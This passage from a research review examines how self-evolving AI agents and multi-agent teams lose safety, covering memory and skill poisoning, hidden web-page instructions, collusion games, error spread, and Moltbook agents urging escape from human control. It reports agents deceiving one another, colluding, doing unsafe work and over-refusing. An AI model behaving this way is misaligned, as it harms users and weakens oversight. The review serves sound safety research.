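In the tool tests, agents reused tools unsafely in 24 to 56 percent of trials. Liu and colleagues report a rate of zero before self-evolution, but that seems to follow from their definition, since an agent that has saved no tools can't reuse one. The models also accepted 82 to 95 percent of the malicious projects. Adding a safety reminder to the prompt cut this to 3.1 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 2.7 percent for Gemini 3 Pro, but Kimi K2 still accepted 86.8 percent.

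Liu and colleagues also found a case in which self-modification did not reduce safety. They let agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where the agents could rewrite the file containing their core instructions. They then gave one agent's rewritten file to four models and tested them with 30 attacks that hid instructions in a web page. All four models resisted at least as well as before. Attack success fell from 53 to 33 percent for the weakest model, but two others resisted only one more attack than before.

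The outcome probably depended on what the agents had read. Of the 100 most popular posts, 34 discussed safety awareness and 12 discussed attacks. An agent that spent two days reading about easy refunds might rewrite its instructions differently.

### Can ordinary experience make an agent unsafe?

Tests with handwritten memories don't show whether an agent's own harmless experience can also make it less safe. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, let agents collect experience only from harmless web and household tasks, then gave them harmful tasks. Attack success rose in all 21 comparisons, across seven models and three sets of safety tests. GPT-4o's rate on harmful browser tasks rose from 37 to 50 percent.

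They also ran a control that SE-Agent's test lacked, replacing the memories with extra instructions of the same length to isolate the effect of a longer prompt. GPT-4o's attack success was 37 percent originally, 38 percent with the extra instructions, and 51 percent with memories from a second method. The content of the memories therefore caused nearly all of the increase.

Zhao and colleagues explain that agents learn from successful experiences how to act but rarely when to stop. For example, a memory of lighting a stove becomes dangerous when someone asks the agent to start a fire. Retrieving more memories at once made agents less safe. However, in 39 percent of the household cases in which memory made Claude Sonnet 4.5 unsafe, the memory only helped the agent produce its answer in the correct format. Those cases reflect greater competence more than greater willingness to do harm.

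The same model had been perfectly safe in Liu and colleagues' memory test. Here, the success rate of attacks on it in household tasks rose from 30.1 to 39.0 percent, so resisting one kind of biased memory did not protect it from every kind.

A rise in unsafe behaviour over time doesn't by itself show that memory is the cause. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran an email assistant on a real Enron mailbox from the period when the company was nearing collapse. Violations accumulated whether or not the assistant had a memory, partly because the emails became more sensitive.

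To separate the two causes, the researchers saved the agent's memory at different stages and gave every version the same requests. They counted a violation only if the agent behaved safely without the memory and the unsafe content came from the memory. Across office assistants with several kinds of memory, the violation rate tended to rise as ordinary experience accumulated. In one scenario, an assistant at a medical practice answers a patient's question using accurate records from another patient's history.

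When the researchers shuffled the order of the experiences, the effect depended mainly on how much experience had accumulated. In Shao and colleagues' refund simulation, by contrast, the collapse was sudden. Both results can be right, because private information may build up steadily, while a bad refund rule can start with one case.

A third study, *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), found less danger from harmless experience. It tested four agents that save skills, all running on MiniMax-M2.7, with several methods for updating the skills. Each agent worked through nine malicious and nine harmless tasks. The researchers then cleared everything except the saved skills and gave the agent three new harmless tasks. In 15 of 21 combinations of agent and method, the agent caused harm in at least some of the new tasks.

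On average, harm occurred in 13.1 percent of the new tasks. When the researchers replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones, the rate fell to 1.5 percent. But in a separate test of two combinations, the rate was 16.0 percent without malicious tasks. These results are consistent only if those two combinations caused almost all the harm in the larger test. Ordinary experience may therefore be safe for most of these systems but quite dangerous for a few.

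### Stronger defences

A reminder in the prompt leaves the bad memory in place. Mao and colleagues instead built SafeEvolve, which checks a skill when the agent writes it and again when a later task retrieves it:

1. A language model reads each new skill and its history, estimates the risk and marks any unsafe passages.
2. A second step deletes or narrows those passages without adding text.
3. When a new task arrives, the system favours skills that are useful and low in risk.
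4. If a task ends in harm, every skill that the agent retrieved for it gets a mark, and skills with too many marks are retired.

In the refund simulation, the last step could have retired the rule about refunds and ratings if something had recognised the refunds as harmful. A variant called SafeEvolve-UP also checks that a repaired skill still works on harmless tasks. The researchers used one agent and two methods of saving skills to compare both versions with SecureClaw, an existing product that applies fixed security rules.

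| Defence | New tasks with harm | New tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| SafeEvolve | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 5.3% | 52.0% |
| SecureClaw | 4.7% | 60.0% |

All three defences prevented most of the harm, and they differed by only one or two tasks out of 150. SecureClaw let the agent finish the most work, so the more elaborate method has no clear advantage here. But the agent retrieved an unsafe skill in 24.7 percent of new tasks with SecureClaw, compared with 8.7 percent with SafeEvolve. Those unsafe skills could cause harm if the fixed rules missed a new danger.

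Another approach is to let the agent correct its memories. In *MemEvoBench*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) mixed misleading entries with accurate ones and asked questions on subjects such as health and finance. In the first round, the bad entries misled Qwen3-235B in 76.9 percent of cases. A safety prompt lowered this to 49.1 percent, and adding a tool for correcting memories lowered it to 20.4 percent. On tasks that required a series of actions, the same combination lowered the rate only from 77.1 to 69.5 percent. An agent may recognise a false statement about medicine more easily than a missing safety check in a procedure that has always worked.

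Storing refusals as well as successes can also help. When Zhao and colleagues did this, attack success rose much less, but the agents completed fewer harmless tasks because they refused too often. A refund agent with many recorded refusals might turn away honest customers.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor meant to catch the problem just before the agent responds. It examines the request and the retrieved memories, and can remove a memory, make the agent answer without memory or send the case for checking. It detected 97.0 and 98.4 percent of violations in two tests. Its practical value also depends on how often it raises false alarms, because an agent that often has to work without its memory loses the benefit of having it.

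Defences can learn from failures too. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026) describes a method called FATE, which retrains the model on its own unsafe attempts. Retraining requires access to the weights and can change behaviour on unrelated tasks. The paper also describes Membrane, which leaves the model unchanged and builds a separate memory of harmful requests, each paired with a similar harmless one. Membrane only screens requests, so it wouldn't stop the refund agent from applying a bad rule to an honest request.

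Researchers still need a common test for comparing these designs. *MemRiskBench* (2026) scores 120 scripted episodes using fixed rules rather than a language model as judge. It leaves for future work whether any memory design, retrieval rule or method of tracking constraints lowers the failure rates it measures.

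## How does unsafe behaviour spread between agents?

Misevolution in one agent does less damage if the agents around it still behave well. When the refund agent learns that generous refunds earn high ratings, the reviewer can still reject those refunds. But the reviewer may learn the same lesson from those ratings or from the same notes, or it may assume that watching for abuse is another agent's job.

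### How a trained habit wears off

Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, studied how experience after deployment can override what a model learned in training. They began with a single agent that solved mathematics problems, either by writing a Python program or by reasoning without one. Each attempt reduced its reward by 0.7 units if it wrote a program and by 0.2 if it didn't. A correct answer earned 1.2 units on an easy problem and 5.0 on a hard one. On an easy problem that it could solve either way, the agent therefore netted 1.0 without a program and 0.5 with one. On a hard problem, writing a program increased the expected reward if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than ten percentage points.

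The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a small Qwen model to write programs. They then gave it up to five rounds of easy problems, followed by a hard one. The model's weights stayed frozen during this test, so only the history in its prompt changed. The table shows the results on 157 hard problems.

| Rounds of easy problems | Trained model: used a program | Trained model: correct | Original model: used a program | Original model: correct |
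|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.3% | 59.2% | 45.2% | 54.8% |
| 1 | 41.4% | 52.2% | 52.9% | 52.9% |
| 2 | 32.5% | 55.4% | 38.2% | 52.2% |
| 3 | 26.8% | 52.9% | 32.5% | 47.8% |
| 4 | 22.3% | 52.2% | 27.4% | 52.2% |
| 5 | 17.2% | 45.2% | 24.8% | 50.3% |

After five rounds, the trained model wrote programs less often than the original model and solved 22 fewer hard problems. An agent could gradually stop making safety checks in the same way. For example, a reviewer that has approved a hundred honest refunds might conclude that checking is a waste of effort.

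Giving up programs probably doesn't explain the whole loss of accuracy. The researchers trained another version on pairs of better and worse responses, a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). After one easy round, this version wrote programs about as often as before (59.2 percent before, 58.6 after), but its accuracy had already fallen from 62.4 to 52.9 percent. The longer prompt may have distracted the agents, and the experiment had no control with an unrelated history of the same length. The prompt printed in the paper beside an olympiad problem offers 1.2 units for a correct answer, not 5.0. If the agents saw that figure on hard problems, a program was worthwhile only if it raised the chance of success by about 42 percentage points, and reasoning without one was often the sensible choice.

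### Eight agents that see one another's choices

Han and colleagues then had eight agents play a three-round game. In each round, all the agents decided at the same time whether to collude, then saw what the others had chosen and how the round had turned out. The researchers had trained some versions of the model, Qwen3-8B, not to collude.

In one version of the game, collusion succeeds if at least four agents join. According to the paper's main description, each colluder's capital is then multiplied by 1.2. If fewer than four join, it is multiplied by 0.8. An agent that abstains keeps what it has.

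Let P be the chance that at least three of the other seven agents collude, so that an eighth agent's decision to join brings success. Colluding then multiplies its capital by an average of

1.2P + 0.8(1 − P) = 0.8 + 0.4P

which is more than 1 when P is above 0.5. An agent that cares only about its expected payoff should therefore collude once success is likelier than not. If each of the others colludes independently with probability p, then

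P = 1 − [(1 − p)⁷ + 7p(1 − p)⁶ + 21p²(1 − p)⁵]

where the terms in brackets are the chances that none, one or two of them collude. P reaches 0.5 when p is about 0.36, so collusion can pay even if most of the other agents are more likely to abstain than to join.

Suppose an agent expects the others to collude as often as they did in the last round.

| Others who colluded last round | Estimated p | Chance of success | Average effect of colluding |
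|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 7 | 14% | 7% | ×0.83 |
| 2 of 7 | 29% | 32% | ×0.93 |
| 3 of 7 | 43% | 64% | ×1.06 |
| 4 of 7 | 57% | 87% | ×1.15 |
| 5 of 7 | 71% | 98% | ×1.19 |

One agent's choice can move the others from the second row to the third. If enough agents collude in the first round, more of them expect collusion to succeed in the second, and their joining makes success more likely. If too few collude, those who tried lose a fifth of their capital, expect fewer others to join next time, and go back to abstaining. A small difference at the start can therefore lead two groups with the same training to behave in opposite ways.

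The same calculation gives a tipping point of 9 percent when success requires two colluders, 64 percent when it requires six and 91 percent when it requires all eight. The experiment followed this pattern. Collusion rose over the three rounds when two or four agents were enough, and fell, often almost to zero, when six or eight had to join.

With a threshold of four, the original model initially colluded 76.8 percent of the time. DPO lowered this to 57.1 percent and reinforcement learning to 35.7 percent, but collusion rose again in later rounds. The 35.7 percent rate is almost exactly at the tipping point, so chance in the first round could decide what such a group did next. In one group trained by reinforcement learning, five agents colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third. The experiment was small. The percentages match 43, 32 and 20 choices out of 56,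 which would be one group of eight in each of the seven settings the researchers wrote.

The agents responded more to the apparent chance of success than to the size of the reward. When a success multiplied capital by 1.8 instead of 1.2, a 20 percent chance was enough to justify colluding. But the larger reward mattered mainly in borderline cases, such as the original model's games with a threshold of six.

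In the prompt printed in the paper, unlike in the main description, success multiplies every agent's capital by 1.2, including that of agents who abstained. Joining therefore helps an agent only if its own choice brings the total to four, and the break-even probability rises from about 36 to 46 percent. An agent that had just seen five others join would gain only about 1 percent by joining too. If the agents played by these rules, the shift from five colluders to eight looks more like imitation than calculation.

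Second, agents decide whether to "invest" in a shared pool, and the prompt doesn't mention collusion or suggest that investing is wrong. A successful investment also makes every agent richer. The game therefore shows that a group's example can override a trained preference, but not that agents would follow one another into something they recognised as harmful.

### A case where training held

The results of Han and colleagues' second group experiment were more favourable to training. Eight agents bargained over a number for six rounds. In one scenario, bar owners wanted a higher limit on night-time noise and residents wanted a lower one. Each agent proposed a value, then scored and commented on the others' proposals, and proposals with better scores had more influence on the new value. The researchers counted a violation whenever an agent failed to push the number in the direction its side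 wanted.

Across 87 test scenarios, violations increased from round to round with the original Qwen model and GPT-4.1 mini. Agents were especially likely to give in when their side was heavily outnumbered. But violations stayed consistently low with the DPO-trained model, so the paper's conclusion that training offers little protection is too broad.

The training examples may explain the difference. The examples for the bargaining test came from every round of earlier negotiations, so the model had practised resisting pressure that had already built up. The researchers describe the examples for the collusion game only as individual decisions. If this explanation is right, designers should train agents on the later stages of an interaction as well as its opening.

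A bargaining violation was also not necessarily bad behaviour. The prompt told agents to maximise their reward and said only that they "generally" preferred a higher or lower value, so a resident who accepted a slightly higher noise limit may have been compromising sensibly.

### Shared records and tools

An agent can also pick up another's mistake without seeing it act, if both can read the same records in memory. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Attacker Needed*, measured a closely related problem, in which one agent serves several users from a shared memory. For example, a hospital user asked for the most frequent laboratory tests and wanted microbiology cultures included for a particular dashboard. The agent saved the case, and when another user later asked only for the most frequent laboratory tests, it included the cultures again.

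The researchers wrote 34 instructions like this one, each reasonable in its original setting. They paired each with up to three related tasks that the agent, running on GPT-4o, could solve without the saved case. The saved case spoiled 60 and 71 percent of attempts in two hospital databases and 57 percent in a simulated office chat. The results show that a store can spread errors even when nobody has made a mistake or attacked it, but the rates don't apply to ordinary use because the researchers chose tasks that the old instruction was likely to affect.

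A language model then cleaned each record before the system saved it, removing anything that applied only to the original user. In the office chat, this cut the rate from 57 to 6 percent. The rate fell less in the hospital databases, from 60 to 41 percent in one and from 71 to 33 percent in the other, because those records also contained program code that still carried out the instruction after the cleaner had deleted it from the text. In one database, 98 percent of the failures without cleaning were wrong answers that looked normal, so a user would have had no reason to check them.

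A team that shares tools faces a similar risk. If the refund agent's bundle calculator divides a discount wrongly and the reviewer checks the result with the same calculator, the two agents will agree on every wrong refund. The reviewer needs a separate method, or at least a few cases that a clerk has worked out by hand.

Ding and colleagues cite research in which harmful content spread more easily through shared memory than through separate memories, and conclude that checking each agent on its own isn't enough. They also describe faults that arise when several agents write to shared memory at the same time. For example, an agent may act on a record that another has just replaced.

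However, some of the evidence they cite is weaker than their summary suggests. They write that an evaluator's bias can reach later agents through stored work, and that no level of contamination is safe. *Memory Contagion* (Liu, 2026) tested this by storing the answers preferred by an evaluator that favoured length. A second agent that read them also wrote longer answers, but only when it ran on an older DeepSeek model. A newer DeepSeek model and Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no effect. A preference for citing authorities did not spread in any of 15 controlled runs. Merging the stored answers into summaries reduced the length effect on the older model by 84 percent.

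### Errors that travel in messages

Separate memories don't protect agents that rely on one another's messages. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model how a false statement spreads this way. In each round, an agent that reads a message containing the error adopts it with probability β, and an agent that already holds the error drops it with probability δ. While few agents hold the error, it tends to spread if

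βρ > δ

where ρ, the spectral radius of the communication network, measures how strongly the connections feed messages back into the group. If all n agents read one another's messages, ρ is n − 1. Suppose β is 10 percent and δ is 30 percent. The error dies out among three agents, because 0.2 is less than 0.3, but it grows among five, because 0.4 is more.

To fit the model, the researchers planted a false statement in teams arranged in four different ways and tracked which agents repeated it or relied on it. The estimates of β ranged from 37 to 92 percent, while δ never exceeded 2.5 percent. By the end, between 82 and 100 percent of agents had adopted the error. Agents almost never corrected the error after accepting it, so a designer might gain more by adding outside checks than by removing a few connections. The formula applies only to errors that circulate. In a one-way chain, ρ is zero,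 but a mistake can still pass from the first agent to the last.

Premature agreement may help unsafe behaviour spread between agents. In the debates that *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) analyses, agents agreed prematurely 70.7 percent of the time after ignoring a tool's result, 1.37 times as often as in comparable debates. After ignoring a correction, they did so 60.4 percent of the time, 1.22 times as often. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends recording where each claim came from and having other agents verify it before any agent stores it.

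Keeping agents apart would block these routes, provided the separation holds. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, found that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to be isolated had communicated with one another.

### A danger that no agent owns

A team can also behave less safely than a single agent even when none of its agents has learned anything bad. If one customer returns 40 pairs of headphones, each agent in the shop's team may do its own job correctly and leave it to another agent to notice the pattern. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility.

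In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for unsafe behaviour spreading between agents by giving the same work to a single agent and to a team of nine, in which a manager agent divided the work among eight programmer agents. In the main task, the agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, because catching that many cases costs at least $1,445 per patient. The researchers wanted to see which goal the agents would sacrifice.

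The experiments covered five Claude models, with about 30 runs for most combinations of model and team design. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the team's program detected sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points below that of the single agent's program. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and at most about 5 for the remaining two. In a second task, the agents built a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, and the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. A test of a single agent, or of a team on another task, is therefore a poor guide to how a team will behave.

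The table shows how much several changes raised the safety score over the ordinary team's, averaged over the five models. In the first task, the score is the share of sepsis cases caught, and in the second it is the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

| Change | Sepsis, in points | News, in points |
|---|---|---|
| One agent instead of a team | +24.1 | +12.4 |
| Safety document and safety lead | +31.8 | +8.5 |
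| Safety lead only | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Safety document only | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Group chat | +12.5 | +4.3 |

The safety lead was one of the programmers, who was responsible for the safety of the whole system and could change any file. The safety document stated the system's safety requirements, and the manager wrote it before dividing the work. Using both was the most reliable remedy, although on the news task one model still scored 8 points below the single agent.

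Several plausible remedies failed to close the gap reliably. The researchers had programmers review one another's work, assigned separate reviewers, and had the manager review everything, trying each arrangement with and without instructions to look for safety problems. They also tried telling every programmer to take responsibility for safety, and telling them to report concerns to the manager. A shop may therefore gain less from giving its reviewer a stronger safety prompt than from giving an agent the job of watching the whole refund process and the authority to stop it. But such an agent needs broad permissions, so a bad change to it could do more damage.

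To find out why the teams did worse, the researchers had a language model read the transcripts. With Mythos Preview, teams were less likely than the single agent to test the finished sepsis program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, and to try to fix the problem when they did notice. Across all five models, these three behaviours accounted statistically for 84 percent of the single agent's advantage on the sepsis task, but only 16 percent on the news task. This doesn't prove that the behaviours caused the advantage, because the researchers only observed them and did not control them. The safety document seems to work differently, since it hardly changed how often teams tested the program. It probably made each programmer more cautious.

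A third set of tests, in which agents wrote consulting proposals, gave similar results for Claude Opus 4.1 and mostly smaller gaps for newer models. Adding an ethics lead outside the normal chain of command raised Opus 4.1's team above the single agent. All the experiments used Claude models, so the remedies may work differently with other models.

The teams did not learn from one task to the next, so a fixed pipeline can have this problem too. An adaptive system could make it worse by creating specialists and narrowing each agent's job. If it selects changes only for refund accuracy, it could also remove a safety lead whose work doesn't raise that score.

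### Simulated societies

These experiments last minutes or hours. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes much longer ones run by the company Emergence AI. In each, ten agents lived for 15 days in a simulated town with more than 40 places and over 120 tools. They had lasting memories, could vote on new rules, and died if they ran out of energy or the others voted to remove them. The rules banned theft, violence and arson, but the agents had tools for all three. Four towns each ran on a different model, and a fifth mixed all four.

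| Model | Alive after 15 days in its own town | Violations per 100 actions, own town | Violations per 100 actions, mixed town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 0.0 | 0.04 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Gizmodo reported that the Grok agents committed 183 crimes and were all dead within four days, while the GPT-5-mini agents did little to keep themselves alive and died within a week. Three of the ten agents in the mixed town survived.

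Akkil and colleagues conclude that an agent's behaviour depends partly on its neighbours, and call the change "normative drift". The evidence that bad behaviour spread is weak. The increase for Claude consists of three violations in 8,168 actions, all by one agent. The largest change was a decrease among Grok agents, which broke the rules about a tenth as often in the mixed town. That comparison is also uncertain, because the Grok town lasted only four days and the mixed town had three Grok agents. Agents with the same model also differed greatly. Two of the three Gemini agents in the mixed town committed 216 of its 237 violations, and the third committed three.

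The crime counts also left out dishonesty. The Claude town had no crimes but the most confirmed deception. In 18 cases, an agent told others it had no credits left and needed help when the town's records showed it still had some. The researchers checked such claims against the records because the language model that first flagged them often mistook true accusations for lies. In the mixed town, none of the 12 confirmed deceptions came from a Claude agent.

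The figures come from one run of each town. Akkil and colleagues report that repeated runs had the same general outcome but different numbers. They chose cheaper models instead of each company's best, and warn against ranking models by these results. To test whether misconduct spreads, they could place one badly behaved agent in otherwise identical towns, vary whether the other agents can see what it does, and repeat each version many times.

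## Must a closed society of self-improving agents become unsafe?

The studies of misevolution found that particular systems became less safe as they changed. In February 2026, researchers made a stronger claim, the self-evolution trilemma. They argued that no society of agents, however it is designed, can evolve itself continuously, stay completely isolated from outside feedback and keep its safety unchanged all at once.

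### How the argument works

The researchers define safety as closeness to a reference distribution, π*, which gives every possible behaviour the probability that human values would assign to it. Write P for the system's own probabilities. The distance between the two is

D(π* ‖ P) = Σ π*(z) · ln(π*(z) / P(z))

where the sum covers every behaviour z. The distance is zero if the two match, and it grows when the system neglects something that π* calls for. Suppose π* has the customer-service team check for fraud in 5 percent of its responses. If the team does so in only 0.1 percent, the distance is at least 0.15. If the share falls to 0.05 percent, the distance is at least 0.18.

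In an isolated system, no update adds new information about π*. The agents can talk to one another, but nobody outside corrects them. In each round t, the system trains on N samples of its own behaviour drawn from Pₜ, which produces Pₜ₊₁.

The first step of the argument uses the data processing inequality, which also appeared in the comparison of teams with single agents. The new version can depend on π* only through the old version, so, in the same notation,

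I(π*; Pₜ₊₁) ≤ I(π*; Pₜ)

The second step concerns rare behaviour. If the system shows a safe behaviour with probability p, the chance that none of its N samples contains it is (1 − p)ᴺ.

| Probability of the behaviour | Expected cases in 1,000 samples | Chance of no cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 37% |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 90% |

When a behaviour is missing from the samples, training does not directly preserve it. The researchers assume that its probability then falls by a fixed fraction on average, apart from a small remainder. As the behaviour becomes rarer, it is missing more often, so it keeps declining. The lost probability may go to unsafe behaviour or to other safe behaviour, and the distance from π* grows either way.

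### What the proof establishes

Under the inequality, information about π* can't increase, but it can stay the same. A refund team could rewrite its bundle calculator every week and never change its fraud rules. It could also save a copy of its original model and reject any update that handles a fixed set of harmful requests less safely than the original did. Neither method needs new information about π*, so both are possible in an isolated system as the researchers define it.

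An agent can also have information about π* without acting in line with it. An agent that always did the opposite of what π* recommends would have as much information about π* as a perfectly safe agent. A closed system could also become safer by using what it already knows. For example, in the tests by Shao and colleagues, some models refused far more malicious software projects when the researchers asked for a safety check. An agent that added such a request to its own prompt would become safer without learning anything new about human values.

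*When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) treats the same inequality as an upper limit on a model's abilities. A closed loop produces no new information about the ability being trained, while outside data or checks against correct answers can add some. For safety, the inequality means that a closed system can't learn a human value it had no information about at the start, but it doesn't mean that the system must forget the values it had.

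The case for forgetting therefore depends on the second step, which assumes the decay. That assumption holds for a very simple learner that sets the probability of each behaviour to its share of the latest sample. Once a behaviour is missing from a sample, its probability is zero and it never returns. With 1,000 samples per round, a behaviour that starts at 0.1 percent has a 37 percent chance of being gone after one round, 84 percent after ten and 91 percent after 20.

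More realistic learners can lose rare cases too. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) repeatedly trained image generators on fresh real images mixed with the previous generator's output, some of which they had deliberately disturbed. After six rounds, the most typical bags had fallen to 57 percent of their original share. Counting bags would not have revealed this loss, because a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags.

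A language model can generalise in ways the simple learner can't. Practice in refusing one kind of fraudulent refund may help it refuse others, and it may process 1,000 honest requests without forgetting how to handle a dishonest one. The assumption partly allows for this, because it applies only when similar behaviours are also missing. But the researchers don't establish which behaviours are similar enough to protect one another in a language model. Earlier experiments in which harmless self-training reduced refusals make some decay plausible, but they don't show that it always happens.

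The theorem also applies only after the system has already departed from π*, when π* gives a behaviour substantial weight but the system shows it, or anything like it, no more than about once in N samples. A team that checked for fraud in 5 percent of its responses would do so about 50 times in 1,000 samples, and the chance of it never doing so would be practically zero. The theorem doesn't prove that such a team will ever reach the stage where the decay begins.

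The definition of safety also makes the conclusion easier to reach. If π* contains many ways of refusing fraudulent refunds, an agent that settled on one polite and correct way would move away from π* and count as less safe, even though it harmed nobody.

The formal result is weaker than the claim of impossibility, since it concludes that isolated self-evolution "typically" degrades safety, and only if the system enters the stage of thin coverage. A proof of impossibility would have to rule out every kind of update, including those that preserve old versions or test changes first. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) makes the more defensible claim that a system can keep changes that are unsafe in new situations if it selects them without considering the relevant safety constraints. It presents this as one possible cause of drift and explicitly does not claim that usefulness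 and safety must conflict.

### Experiments on two closed systems

The trilemma's proponents also ran two systems for 20 rounds each, both built on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weights model. In the first, one agent wrote questions and another learned to answer them through reinforcement learning. The answering agent's results then helped train the questioner. In the second, one agent discussed a topic with all the others in each round, and the system stored a summary in memory.

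The researchers tested the agents from every round with 50 harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark. They used GCG, an attack that searches for extra text that makes a model comply. GPT-3.5 Turbo judged whether each attack had succeeded, and the answers also received a separate harm score from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). The researchers also tested truthfulness on the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which cover subjects such as health and law.

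| Measure | Reinforcement learning | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Rose steadily | Rose more slowly |
| Average harm score | Rose from 3.6 to 4.1 | Rose less |
| Truthfulness | Fell | Fell more steeply |

A rise of half a point is equivalent to 25 of the 50 answers each becoming one grade worse. But the agents were already giving quite harmful answers under attack at the start, so the experiment didn't show a safe system becoming unsafe.

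The experiment also can't show that isolation caused the decline, because neither system was compared with one that received outside safety information. A better test would run two copies of a system with the same training and have people correct unsafe answers in only one. Earlier studies found similar declines in systems that received feedback from real programs or websites, so safety can fall without isolation.

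It is also unclear how isolated the first system was. The researchers based it on a framework whose published version, described in *Dr. Zero* (2026), gives its agents an external search engine, and they don't say whether they removed the search engine. In the original work, performance usually peaked after two or three rounds. If the same was true here, most of the 20 rounds added risk for little improvement.

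Neither system used the update in the theorem, which trains a model to reproduce samples of its own behaviour. The first system trained on rewards, and the second accumulated text. The results fit the prediction that safety will decline, but they don't test the proposed mechanism.

### Was Moltbook a closed society?

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a forum where only AI agents were meant to post. People create the agents and describe each one's personality in a file called SOUL.md. An agent typically runs every four hours or more, reads the forum and decides whether to post.

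The trilemma's proponents treat Moltbook as a closed society and use conversations from it to illustrate six kinds of failure. In one, agents joined an invented religion called Crustafarianism. In another, an agent named WinWard urged others to break free of human control, and the others praised the idea. In a third, some agents added details to a plan for destroying human civilisation.

Selected conversations show that such things happened, but not how common they were or whether they increased. *Agents in the Wild* studied 27,269 agents over nine days and found 21 times as much pro-human as anti-human sentiment, although adversarial posts received six times the engagement of normal ones. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) found that risky instructions were more likely than others to draw replies that enforced norms, so some agents corrected others, at least in words.

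Some of the chosen examples are also ambiguous. When one agent posted what looked like a secret access key, others warned against using it and recommended replacing it. The researchers still classify the exchange as collusion, because the replies also joined in the joke. They count both an agent that repeated one stock phrase and agents that invented a compact symbolic language as communication failures. If such different behaviors both support the theory, few conversations could be evidence against it.

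The larger problem is that people could intervene at any time. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that people write the files that set the agents' beliefs, topics and posting rules. An agent can edit its own SOUL.md if its owner allows it, and *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) cites reports of personality drift and hostile behaviour after such edits. Some Moltbook agents may modify themselves, but their owners can also rewrite them or tell them what to post.

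Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to use the timing of posts to distinguish agents' autonomy from human influence. An agent that follows its schedule should post at regular intervals, while a person may prompt it at any moment. For each agent, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average. An agent whose gaps average four hours with a standard deviation of one hour scores 0.25. Among 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3 percent scored below 0.5, which suggests autonomy, and 54.8 percent scored above 1.0, which suggests human influence. The rest were unclear.

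Two of the trilemma's examples look doubtful on this evidence. One is Crustafarianism, which was first posted about by an account with irregular timing. The other involves WinWard, one of four accounts that produced 32 percent of all the comments collected, almost entirely on one day. When several of these accounts commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Li concludes that one person controlled all four, but their comments were unusually varied, which is evidence against this.

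The percentages are rough because no one knows which posts people prompted, and an agent may post irregularly for other reasons. Li uses a shutdown of the site to validate the method, but the paper gives conflicting accounts of whether human-influenced or autonomous agents returned first. The argument that the agents were not isolated doesn't depend on the exact share, because a security flaw let people post directly as any agent, and roughly 17,000 human accounts controlled the 1.5 million agents the site claimed to have.

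### Did the agents change one another?

The trilemma's proponents assume that agents on Moltbook shaped one another's behaviour. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, found little sign of this. They compared each agent's most and least popular posts with the posts it wrote next, and the later posts moved no closer to the popular ones than expected by chance. Agents also did not write more like a post after commenting on it. But *MoltNet* (2026) reports that agents responded to upvotes, drifted from their assigned personalities and converged on community norms.

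A community can become more uniform without any agent changing, which may explain part of the disagreement. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) followed 42 communities for 100 days. Posts became significantly more alike in 12 communities and less alike in eight. But agents active for at least ten weeks did not grow more similar to one another. Newcomers tended to join communities whose posts already resembled theirs, and agents that fitted in stayed slightly longer, an average of 3.7 weeks compared with 3.4.

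Individual agents did become more repetitive. Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026), in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, measured how much an agent's posts within a week differed in meaning. Identical text scores zero, and two unrelated posts by different Reddit users score about 0.89. Agents averaged 0.49, while comparable Reddit users averaged 0.79. The agents' score fell by about 0.013 per week over their first four weeks.

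In interviews, owners of more varied agents said they supplied broader material. In a survey, 13 of 33 such owners said their most recent change was to their agent's model settings, tools or information sources, compared with 1 of 17 owners of less varied agents. This suggests that outside input helps, but the owners weren't assigned at random, and an agent with a narrow job naturally writes about fewer things.

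Laboratory groups provide more useful evidence about real isolation than Moltbook does. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) let groups of three agents talk for up to 1,000 rounds with no set topic, outside information or training. The agents' vocabulary kept growing, but the range of meanings narrowed. A single model reading its own earlier output showed a similar pattern, so talking to other agents may not be the cause. The experiments support the idea that closed systems lose variety, but they did not measure safety, and a group can keep repeating itself without becoming more willing to do harm.

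### What outside information can do

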